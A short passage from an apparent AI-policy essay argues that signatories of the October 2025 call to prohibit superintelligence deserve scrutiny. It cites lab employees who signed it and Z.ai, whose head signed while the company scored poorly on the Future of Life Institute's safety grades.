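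People who support a halt should face the same questions, because signing a call for one is easy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but none of those companies' leaders. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, signed it. By the following summer, Z.ai had not published a safety framework, and the institute's reviewers gave the company a D− overall and an F for existential safety.
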